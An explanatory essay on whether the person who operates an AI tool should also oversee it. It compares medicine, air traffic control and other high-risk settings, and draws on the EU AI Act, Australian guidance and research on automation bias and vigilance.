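# Should the person who works with an AI system also oversee it? Medicine compared with aviation, transport and other high-risk settings

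## The two roles and the case for and against combining them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch an AI system and step in when its output could do harm. It matters most where a mistake can injure someone, as in a hospital, a cockpit, a nuclear plant or a car on a public road. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Researchers had studied the same job in aviation and nuclear power for decades before that law, but they have not settled whether it should go to the person who already works with the system or to someone else.

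*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed example of a radiologist who reads head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. Her AI tool marks suspicious regions, estimates the probability of a bleed, and moves worrying cases up her list. If it mistakes a harmless calcification for blood, she overrules it, corrects the report and signs it. She therefore both reads the scans and checks the tool that helps her read them.

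US air traffic control usually separates the two roles. Controllers direct the aircraft, using software that tracks flights and warns of possible collisions, while a supervisor watches the room. Under *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*, part of the standing orders of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the supervisor monitors traffic flow, assigns controllers to positions, listens to radio traffic when workload permits and makes corrections on the spot. The FAA's *Watch Supervision Assignments* (2025) made supervision a separate post with no other operational duties wherever possible, and managers must report every period when they cannot staff it that way. The rule generally does not apply to midnight shifts, and when a controller works alone, supervision is part of that controller's duties.

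The radiologist and the controllers are operators, meaning they work directly with an AI system to get a task done. An overseer is assigned to watch the system, and sometimes its operator, and can step in to reduce risk. The supervisor is an overseer, and so is the radiologist. One person can be both operator and overseer because, as Gaube and colleagues state explicitly, the terms refer to roles, not people. The roles are combined when one person holds both and separate when the overseer is someone else. In either case, Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a deliberate arrangement in which an organisation designates people for the job, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. A user who happens to spot an error has done something useful, but that alone does not make her an overseer.

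### Gates and switches

People who write about AI often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace them with a causal test of whether the process would still produce an output without the person. She is a gate if it would not, because the process needs her contribution, and a switch if it would but she could stop or change the output.

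The difference can depend on a small change in design. On an older scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss, at level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. On that scale, this is one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, because if the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level five and goes ahead at level six.

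One person can be both a gate and a switch within a single journey. Baum and Laux imagine an automated car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, which makes her a gate for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless she objects, so she is a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to be either, although she might adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a form of correction in advance.

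In their account, oversight is a prepared form of the switch. An overseer has been systematically prepared for the job, can consciously monitor the AI and intervene, and so can substantially reduce the risks that come from it. They admit that there is no settled threshold for "substantially". Under this definition, a worker who must sign off on every case does not oversee the AI if she approves without looking, even though no case proceeds without her. Someone who monitors the AI and lets every output through may still be overseeing it well, provided she would have stopped a bad one.

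In the head-CT example, the test gives a different answer for each of two processes. The radiologist is a gate for the report, because no report goes out without her signature. She can act as a switch for the AI's marking and sorting of scans, which runs whether or not she agrees with it. Baum and Laux find no logical barrier that prevents one person from holding both roles. They also see a practical reason to allow it, because sometimes bringing in another overseer is not feasible and the person already doing the work is the only plausible choice.

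Baum and Laux are still uneasy about combining the roles. A person who acts as a gate is part of the process she has to judge, and they expect this to lead to role conflicts, conflicts of interest and automation bias. In the reading room, for example, she has to finish the list as an operator while stopping to question results as an overseer. If she has already accepted an AI finding and acted on it, faulting the AI also means faulting herself. Working inside the process keeps her engaged and familiar with it, but may reduce her critical distance. Baum and Laux base this on an analysis of the roles and did not measure how much distance people lose, so their argument identifies likely problems without establishing how large they are.

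### What watching does to people

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. A radiologist shows it when she reports a bleed because the tool marked one, or passes quickly over a scan because the tool marked nothing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that psychologists understand it mainly in terms of where people direct their attention. The factors it lists include tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, task complexity, screen design and whether the person has to answer for the result.

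Several of those factors come from the workplace and affect a separate overseer as much as an operator, so separating the roles does not by itself remove automation bias. Strong efforts to counter it may lead people to overcorrect and discount correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a single decision rarely proves automation bias. An investigator usually needs many decisions to see the pattern, which is a problem when the task is to explain why one patient was harmed.

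Separate overseers have their own problem, the vigilance decrement: the longer people only watch, the worse they become at noticing rare events. Research on it began after the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, reports that detection in his laboratory studies fell after about the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

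Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment, defines a watcher's sensitivity (*d′*) as the distance between the distributions of evidence produced by real signals and by noise, divided by their standard deviation. The criterion is the amount of evidence the watcher requires before raising an alarm. Fewer detections could result from lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion, or both. Two of the earliest papers to apply the theory, both from 1963, disagreed about which was responsible. Klein and Feltmate stress another possibility, that the person has stopped paying attention, which is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data.

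The dispute matters in practice for oversight. A supervisor whose criterion has drifted sees an odd reading and decides it is probably nothing, so an instruction to report every doubt might help her. The same instruction would not help a supervisor whose mind has wandered. These experiments should also be applied to a control room with caution, because Mackworth's subjects waited for brief signals on a dull display. A supervisor who assigns positions, answers calls and manages traffic has a more varied job, and interruptions were among the things that helped.

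Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial process plants, gave the classic statement of the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She described designers who consider human operators unreliable and automate as much as possible, but still leave people the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes both harder.

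Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice, and he takes control just when the plant is misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has no such chance. She also concluded from vigilance studies that people cannot keep watch for long, so an alarm has to do it, and somebody must then notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A harder problem is that the computer has the job because it does it better than the person, who must nevertheless judge whether its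 decisions are acceptable.

Bainbridge summed this up as a paradox in which automation gives the human a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is actually running the process. This partly supports combining the roles, but the capable monitor she describes is someone who still does the work. A radiologist who accepts AI drafts all day is an operator in title but practises less and less of the operator's skill, so her skill will fade too. Bainbridge did not think a supervisor would solve the problem, since a supervisor who has not practised cannot take over either. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) restates the point for current AI, arguing that people stay competent to oversee work by practising it, and that AI now does the work they would have practised on. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of manual control in every shift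 or, failing that, time on a simulator.

### Reasons to give one person both roles

Most arguments for combining the roles start with expertise. Judging whether an AI has read a scan correctly takes much the same knowledge as reading the scan, and the operator already has it. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer is typically either an expert in the subject or someone trained in detecting AI failures. The need for expertise is a good reason not to have a technician without radiology knowledge oversee an AI's reading of a head CT. It is a weaker reason against using a second radiologist, who knows just as much as the first, so the argument does not really favour combining the roles where qualified people are plentiful.

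Context is harder for an outside overseer to duplicate. A radiologist reading a scan has the patient's earlier images and some idea of why the emergency doctor ordered it, and she weighs the AI's marks against all of this. The operators Bainbridge described built up the same kind of up-to-date knowledge of their plant. An outsider has to reconstruct that knowledge before forming a view, and may miss a detail that shows the AI's answer is clearly wrong.

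That reconstruction takes time, and so does passing a message between two people. If an output takes effect within a minute, an overseer down the corridor may be unable to stop it in time. But for failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted reliable automatic protection, because no human could work out what was happening quickly enough. Combining the roles therefore helps most when the operator has time to act but a separate overseer would not.

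Of the reasons for combining the roles, engagement is the closest to the vigilance research. Someone who must act on information keeps looking at it, whereas someone who only monitors has to stay attentive with nothing to do. Bainbridge accepted that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for control, but added that they may be just as poor as anyone else at noticing changes in the rest. Engagement therefore helps operators notice problems in the part of the system they are handling, but perhaps few problems elsewhere.

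A separate overseer must also be paid, trained and scheduled. Overseers often come from the same short supply of specialists who do the front-line work, so their time is taken from treating patients or directing aircraft. The FAA calls standalone supervision critical to safety, but does not require it on most midnight shifts unless resources permit or circumstances warrant it.

### Reasons to appoint someone else

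A separate overseer can bring fresh judgment. Once an operator has seen the AI's answer and begun to work from it, her own reading is no longer independent, and changing course means undoing her own work. Someone new to the case can form a view first and compare it with the AI's answer afterwards. But this benefit depends on how the overseer thinks as well as on her having a separate role. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an AI warning system in intensive care. She is formally outside the process and can override it, but after long use, her sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system, so she may well miss the same cases it does.

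Combining the roles also divides the operator's limited attention between doing the task and checking the machine. When the workload grows, the operator can skip the checking without anyone noticing straight away. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. This is the strongest case for a standalone supervisor, who doesn't have to divide attention in this way. But such a supervisor is prone to the vigilance decrement, because attention tends to drift without a task to hold it. An organisation that separates the roles therefore has to give the overseer something to do besides watch.

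How independent an overseer's judgment is from the operator and the system depends on incentives and reporting lines. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs over critical engagement. An operator under such a target loses time whenever she stops to question an output. An overseer with a different manager and different targets does not face that pressure, and she can also correct the operator more easily than the operator can correct herself. Hiring a second person is not enough to secure these benefits. If both people report to the manager who sets the throughput target, the overseer comes under the same pressure as the operator.

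Dividing responsibility between two people can also leave problems unaddressed. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI that scores job applicants, they wrote down who was responsible for what and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. They also list unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as a way oversight can fail in air traffic control. Combining the roles avoids this particular confusion because the person doing both has no one else to leave the checking to.

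### Help from outside the front line

Baum and Laux offer two remedies for cases where one person has to hold both roles. The first is to design the system so that it compares the operator's judgment with an independent benchmark and shows her where they differ. In radiology, the system could record the radiologist's reading before showing the AI's, then display any difference so that she has to resolve it consciously. The second is to leave the operator in charge of individual cases and have independent people above her review the system as a whole.

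Gaube and colleagues give that second idea its fullest form. They divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight watches single outputs and corrects them before they do harm. Systemic oversight reviews many outputs together, in order to find patterns of error and change the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight checks that the system and its use meet legal and organisational rules. In the head-CT example the layers look like this:

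| Layer | Who holds it | What they watch | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | AI marks and scores, set against the scan and the patient's history | Continuously | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion, escalate urgently |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Retrain or redesign the tool, change protocols, suspend its use |
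| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of patient harm, use outside the approved purpose | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

Suppose the tool keeps missing small bleeds on scans blurred by patient movement. The radiologist catches one, corrects the report and logs the discrepancy. She sees a single bad output, but a clinical safety officer who sees a dozen such entries in a month can recognise a fault in the tool. The hospital's governance committee can then limit the tool to certain patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it and inform the vendor. If the fault breaches the terms on which a regulator approved the product, the regulator can order retraining or withdraw approval. These people don't need to be present when the radiologist reads a scan, and they don't share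 her reasons for accepting the tool's output.

The arrangement depends heavily on its lowest layer, the person using the tool. When a radiologist overrides the tool, the record shows a disagreement that others can count. If a tired radiologist wrongly agrees with the tool that a scan is clear, the record shows no discrepancy. Senior staff may learn of the miss from a later scan, an incident report or a negligence claim, and they can then protect future patients. Only someone else who looked at the scan before the report went out could have caught the error in time for this patient, and experiments are needed to show how often a second person would.

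## What the EU AI Act and Australian guidance say about who oversees

European law will not require a hospital to provide a second person to oversee an AI system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A tool that marks bleeds on head CTs counts as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 14 does not specify whether the radiologist who uses the tool may also oversee it.

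### What the provider and the hospital each have to do

The Act divides the work between a provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it under its own authority, as the hospital does in the head-CT example. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26(2), which Laux and Ruschemeier quote in their analysis of the Act, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

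Article 14(4) lists five things these people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A hospital could meet each of them with combined or with separate roles:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Combined: the reporting radiologist oversees | Separate: a second radiologist oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She learns which bleeds the tool tends to miss and looks for them as she reads | He learns the same and watches the tool's marks across the whole department |
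| Stay aware of automation bias | She records her own reading before the tool shows its marks | He reads the scan before he sees the marks or her draft |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what the tool's probability score means | He knows too, and can see the score she saw |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She ignores a mark and writes her own report | He holds back her report and asks for a reading without the tool |
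| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She switches the tool off and works from an unsorted list | He switches it off for everyone |

The article refers to overseers in the plural, so a hospital could presumably also divide the listed tasks among several people. For example, the radiologist might override individual results while the clinical lead decides whether to suspend the tool.

Some of the wording fits combined roles better. The user is the person who disregards an output. The clause on automation bias applies especially to systems that inform or advise a human decision-maker, who is the person most exposed to that bias. A deployer can also be a single person. A dermatologist in solo practice who uses an AI tool to assess moles is both deployer and operator, and she must also be the overseer unless she pays someone else to do it. A general ban on combining the roles would make it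 hard for her to use the tool lawfully.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a hospital can name its radiologists as overseers and change little else. The best legal objection would probably rest on the word "support" in Article 26(2). If support includes time, even a radiologist with excellent training lacks the required support when they have far too many scans to read.

### Automation bias as a legal duty

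Article 14 names automation bias, the only psychological bias mentioned in the Act. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The explicit duty to help overseers stay aware of this bias falls on the provider, which doesn't control many of its causes. For example, the vendor of a head-CT tool decides how the marks look on the screen but not how many scans each radiologist reads in a shift, which is up to the hospital.

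Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading it together with Article 14, so that deployers who control the causes of the bias must also make overseers aware of it. This reading is plausible, but no court has been able to confirm it because the duties do not apply yet. It matters most when the same person operates and oversees the system, since a warning on the screen does little for an operator who already knows she should check but has no time.

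Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will interpret the duty as only requiring them to tell overseers that the bias exists. They reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, a provider that never finds out whether its warnings work has not done enough.

Enforcing the duty would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and check the time stamps on their decisions. The time stamps would show, for example, whether a radiologist had agreed with the tool within a few seconds on hundreds of scans in a row. A hospital with a separate overseer would also have a second set of judgments to compare with the radiologist's.

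A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. If competent people can disagree about whether the output was wrong, it is hard to prove that automation bias led one of them to accept it. This is less of a problem in medicine, where a later scan often shows whether there was a bleed.

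### Overseers without time or power

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The paper describes twelve assumptions about human oversight that often turn out to be wrong, for example that the person in charge knows what to do or has the authority to do it. It covers automated decisions with and without AI and offers no legal interpretation. It uses "operator" for the person who supervises the system, whom Gaube and colleagues would call the overseer.

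One of its cases shows how combining the two roles can fail. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. The advisers who worked with job seekers also officially supervised the system and could override it. But they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers were well placed to know the job seekers, which is the usual argument for letting operators oversee, but they could rarely use that knowledge.

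Separate overseers can be just as powerless. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, separate from the process as critics of combined roles would want, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

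The EDPS also questions the assumption that overseers will want to protect the people affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

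Experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), summarised by the EDPS, suggest that employees may behave this way even without explicit targets. The researchers studied 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI system. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implicit. A second employee of the same company would presumably tend to do the same.

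The EDPS discusses several remedies, including the four-eyes principle, under which a second person reviews or validates critical decisions. In the sequential version, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, both people decide at the same time without knowing each other's answer, so neither influences the other. The EDPS considers the parallel version well suited to fast, safety-critical work such as air traffic control and medical diagnostics. It does not recommend any single model for every setting.

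### Two people for one face match

The Act does require a second person for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these people are gates, because the deployer may not act without their confirmation. EU rules for algorithmic trading also require a second monitor, although for a different purpose.

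Suppose data protection law allows a football stadium to use cameras to look for banned supporters. The system matches a man at the turnstile to someone on its list, and a guard compares the camera image with the stored photograph and decides that they show the same person. The stadium still may not turn him away until a second guard has made the comparison separately and agreed. If she disagrees or can't tell, the man goes in. If only one trained guard is on duty, the stadium cannot act on the match at all. Even stopping him to ask for identification would probably count as acting on it.

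The rule protects people who are wrongly matched. Suppose each guard wrongly confirms 10 of every 100 false matches and correctly confirms 90 of every 100 true ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1 false match in 100, so far fewer innocent people are stopped. But both will confirm only 81 true matches in 100, so the stadium misses 19 banned supporters instead of 10. In practice the guards' mistakes will often be related, because both see the same blurred image and know that the machine has reported a match. The second guard then adds less protection than these figures suggest.

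The rule therefore suits a setting where the main danger is acting on a false match. A hospital that copied it for head CTs, and treated a bleed as real only when two radiologists agreed, would miss more bleeds. To catch more of them, it would have to act when either radiologist reported a bleed, which would also lead to more false alarms.

Article 14(5) also only partly separates the roles of operator and overseer. The guard who operates the system can be one of the two people who verify a match, and both can report to the same manager. The article requires them to verify the match "separately" but does not specify whether the second guard may know what the first one decided. A cautious stadium would use the parallel version of the four-eyes principle and hide the first guard's answer from the second.

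The two-person requirement has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It does not apply to systems used in these areas where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. If a country's law exempts its police on this ground, one officer could confirm a street-camera match alone, though the rest of Article 14 would still apply. In these areas a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the people with the most to lose from a mistake may not get the second check.

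### The Australian advice

Australian officials addressed the division of roles more directly. *Accountability*, part of a pilot AI assurance framework from the government's Digital Transformation Agency, told agencies to identify who was responsible for using the AI's insights and decisions, for monitoring its performance, and for data governance. It recommended that, where feasible, the same person not hold all three roles.

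This is weaker than a rule that operators should not oversee, because one official could be responsible for both use and monitoring as long as somebody else looked after the data. The advice also concerned senior officers who answer for a system, who may not work with it every day. The Digital Transformation Agency expected operators to combine use and oversight to some extent, since it wanted them to have enough training to monitor and critically evaluate the results.

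Still, unlike Article 14, the Australian advice treats the concentration of duties in one person as a risk, however competent that person is. Under the EU rules, a hospital has to ask whether its overseer has the right skills and powers, while an agency following the Australian pilot also had to ask about the overseer's other responsibilities.

### Dates, standards and medical devices

None of the EU duties described here apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and recruitment, and a year later for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed both dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the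 law firm Cuatrecasas.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on providers' quality management, and were still working on the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, which would give providers a better idea of what effective oversight requires.

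The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming Commission guidelines on the general requirements for high-risk systems, risk management and quality management. None of the provisions these guidelines cover specifies who should oversee an AI system.

For hospitals, the larger uncertainty is whether the AI Act will continue to apply directly to medical devices. They are now in Section A of Annex I, where the Act applies alongside device law. During negotiations over the amending law, members of the European Parliament proposed moving them to Section B. The Act would then mostly not apply directly, and device law would have to contain equivalent requirements. The campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The industry association MedTech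 Europe argued in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the move would not reduce oversight and would spare manufacturers a duplicate procedure.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the amending law lets the Commission limit duties under the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. The dispute is now about a reform of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says this would make device rules the primary framework for medical AI. The European Parliament's health committee has backed the reform and kept most of the Commission's text, as the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German testing association TÜV-Verband, whose members have a commercial interest in independent testing, objected that exemptions from the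 AI Act could create new risks for patients.

The outcome could affect the two halves of the oversight duty differently. According to the amending law, the sectoral rules for Section B products will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15. Manufacturers would therefore still have to design devices that people can oversee, as Article 14 requires, but the range excludes Article 26, under which hospitals must assign a competent overseer. If medical devices move to Section B, legislators would apparently have to write that duty into device law separately, or hospitals would no longer have it under EU rules on AI.

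## Doctors who oversee the AI tools they use

European law lets hospitals choose who oversees an AI tool, but in practice the overseer is usually the doctor who uses it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), published in the medical journal The BMJ, gives an example. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid gland with ultrasound and finds a nodule. She judges it to be a benign cyst, but her AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

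Such tools are already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared six AI platforms for assessing thyroid nodules on ultrasound, as Cipriano (2026) reports in *AI tools expand in thyroid cancer diagnosis*. In published studies they performed as well as less experienced doctors, or better, so the endocrinologist can't simply dismiss the flag as a glitch. What her choice costs depends on who turns out to be right:

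| | The nodule is a cyst | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the AI's output | The patient has a needless biopsy and perhaps further treatment. The doctor probably faces no complaint. | The patient gets a prompt diagnosis. |
| She overrides it | The patient avoids a biopsy. The doctor spends extra time reassuring the patient and documenting her reasons. | The patient's diagnosis and treatment come late. The doctor may be liable for the delay. |

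If the doctor wrongly accepts the flag, the patient bears most of the consequences. Overriding it takes up her time immediately, even when she is right, and could lead to a lawsuit if she is wrong. She therefore has a personal reason to order the biopsy even when she is fairly sure the patient doesn't need it.

### The case for the treating doctor

The usual arguments from expertise and context apply strongly here. The endocrinologist is trained to tell a cyst from a cancer, and because she held the probe herself, she can look again from another angle. She also knows what the patient wants, which matters because a frail patient might refuse surgery even for a confirmed cancer.

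The endocrinologist is also already legally responsible for the diagnosis, so letting her overrule the tool gives the decision to the person who must answer for it. She has more time than the driver of an automated car, who may have only a few seconds to take over. A thyroid nodule will usually still be there next week, so she can repeat the scan or ask a colleague.

Regulators and professional bodies broadly support having doctors oversee the AI tools they use. Under FDA guidance quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, AI products should give clinicians enough information to "apply their own judgment when making final decisions". The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" doctors' decision making, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).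 John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). NHS England and the World Health Organization also favour AI that supports clinicians over AI that replaces them, according to *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* by Lawton, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2025). Patients seem to agree. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for the doctor performing an endoscopy to oversee the AI.

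These statements are mostly about who should make the final decision. A doctor can make the final decision without being good at catching the tool's mistakes, and none of the statements rules out a second overseer.

### Knowing medicine and knowing the tool

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that medical expertise is enough to oversee AI tools. Regulators and hospitals check these tools before doctors use them, but in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) argues that clinicians must still do much of the work of making them safe and are poorly prepared for it. He cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well in the hospital where its developers built it but failed in others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor could be excellent at recognising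 pneumonia and not know that the tool had this fault.

According to The Regulatory Review's account of Price's argument, researchers found that clinicians often miss flawed or biased models even with tools that explain the models' output. Developers also leave out basic information. They disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

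In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist needs to know how often the tool's flag is right when she judges a nodule to be a cyst. Suppose doctors at her clinic judge 1,000 nodules to be benign cysts, but 5 are cancers. The tool flags 4 of the 5 cancers and 50 of the 995 harmless nodules, so only 4 of its 54 flags, or about 7%, are right. If a second tool flagged the same 4 cancers but only 5 harmless nodules, 4 of its 9 flags, or 44%, would be right. The second tool's flags deserve far more weight, but the doctor can't tell from the image which kind of tool she has. Someone has to collect results from many patients and give her the figure.

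The doctor who uses an AI tool is unlikely to be the best person to oversee it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a clinician may be unable to inspect the training data, modify an update or notice on her own that the tool's performance has drifted. Her medical knowledge is therefore a good reason to let her judge single outputs, but not to rely on her to judge the tool itself.

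### Attention already spent on the patient

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) made an early statement of the objection about attention in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. They argued that human watchfulness is too unreliable to keep AI safe, and proposed design changes to support it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues add that clinicians already care for patients at the limits of their time and attention. Appointment time is limited even when the medical problem, such as the nodule, may be able to wait a week.

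A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes doctors turning from decision-makers into reviewers who accept, reject or revise what an AI has produced. People monitor automation less carefully when it is highly reliable, so doctors may oversee a tool less well as it improves. Hospitals often introduce AI to reduce doctors' workload, but checking every output thoroughly takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

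The thyroid case is easy in one respect, because the endocrinologist formed her own opinion and the AI contradicted it, which gave her a reason to look again. If she and the tool both mistake a cancer for a cyst, nothing prompts a second look. AHRQ lists confirmation bias among the likely problems because doctors may check an output less carefully when it supports what they already suspect.

### Who answers for a mistake

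The most disputed part of the case for having doctors oversee the AI tools they use is their legal responsibility. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Lawton and colleagues call a doctor in this position a "liability sink", because she absorbs liability for harm that began with developers' and buyers' choices, over which she had no control.

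Their project staged mock consultations in which experienced clinicians treated actors using a simulated AI tool. Diabetes specialists had to decide whether to move a patient to insulin, and obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean section. The tool had six versions, which gave different amounts of information and direction, and each clinician tried three. The researchers then interviewed the clinicians and surveyed the actors. Both groups believed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened.

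That result shows what people expect, but a court might decide differently. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* explains that a hospital may share liability if it uses an untested tool or fails to train its staff, and that a developer may be liable for a flawed system. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, also has links to an organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims. But the expectation matters even if it is legally wrong, because a doctor who thinks she will be blamed has a reason to order the biopsy or stop using the tool.

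Doctors may also be losing influence over decisions for which they remain responsible. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible, while two pointed out that vendors, developers and the people who design hospital workflows increasingly influence the decision. If the doctor is blamed for a software fault, the company that could fix it has less reason to.

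In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that having a doctor in the loop gives symbolic reassurance more than real protection. In many poorer countries, they say, workload makes constant human checking unrealistic and may even increase the risk. They also argue that a single reviewer is badly placed to see some harms. For example, if a tool does worse for older women from one ethnic minority, a doctor who sees three such patients a year will hardly notice the pattern.

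The article argues that the organisations that design and deploy the tools should bear more of the liability, that communities should have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and that clinicians should treat AI as one input among several in their deliberations. It argues from political and feminist theory, so it explains how oversight could become a formality but not how often it does.

### What the role would need

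Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) offer a more hopeful reply in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. They agree that a doctor's involvement does not amount to oversight by itself, but think it can protect patients if the doctor has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene.

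The endocrinologist's knowledge would include the tool's error rate at her own clinic. She might need time for a longer appointment whenever she and the tool disagree. She would have authority if she could decline a biopsy without first persuading a manager, and she would be able to intervene if the clinic could run normally with the tool switched off. Almost all of this depends on the hospital, which is why van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for it from when they buy a system until they retire it. Without that support, a doctor could easily end up like Poland's employment advisers, who had the power to override the algorithm but could rarely use it.

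Price also recommends training, monitoring and a clear, limited role for clinicians, but only as short-term measures. In the long run, he wants regulators to test medical AI on the assumption that clinicians will provide little oversight, and experts to audit random samples of the AI's work. The disagreement is partly about money, since the treating doctor may be a good overseer in a hospital that can afford to meet the four conditions, but a small or underfunded hospital may never meet them.

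### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

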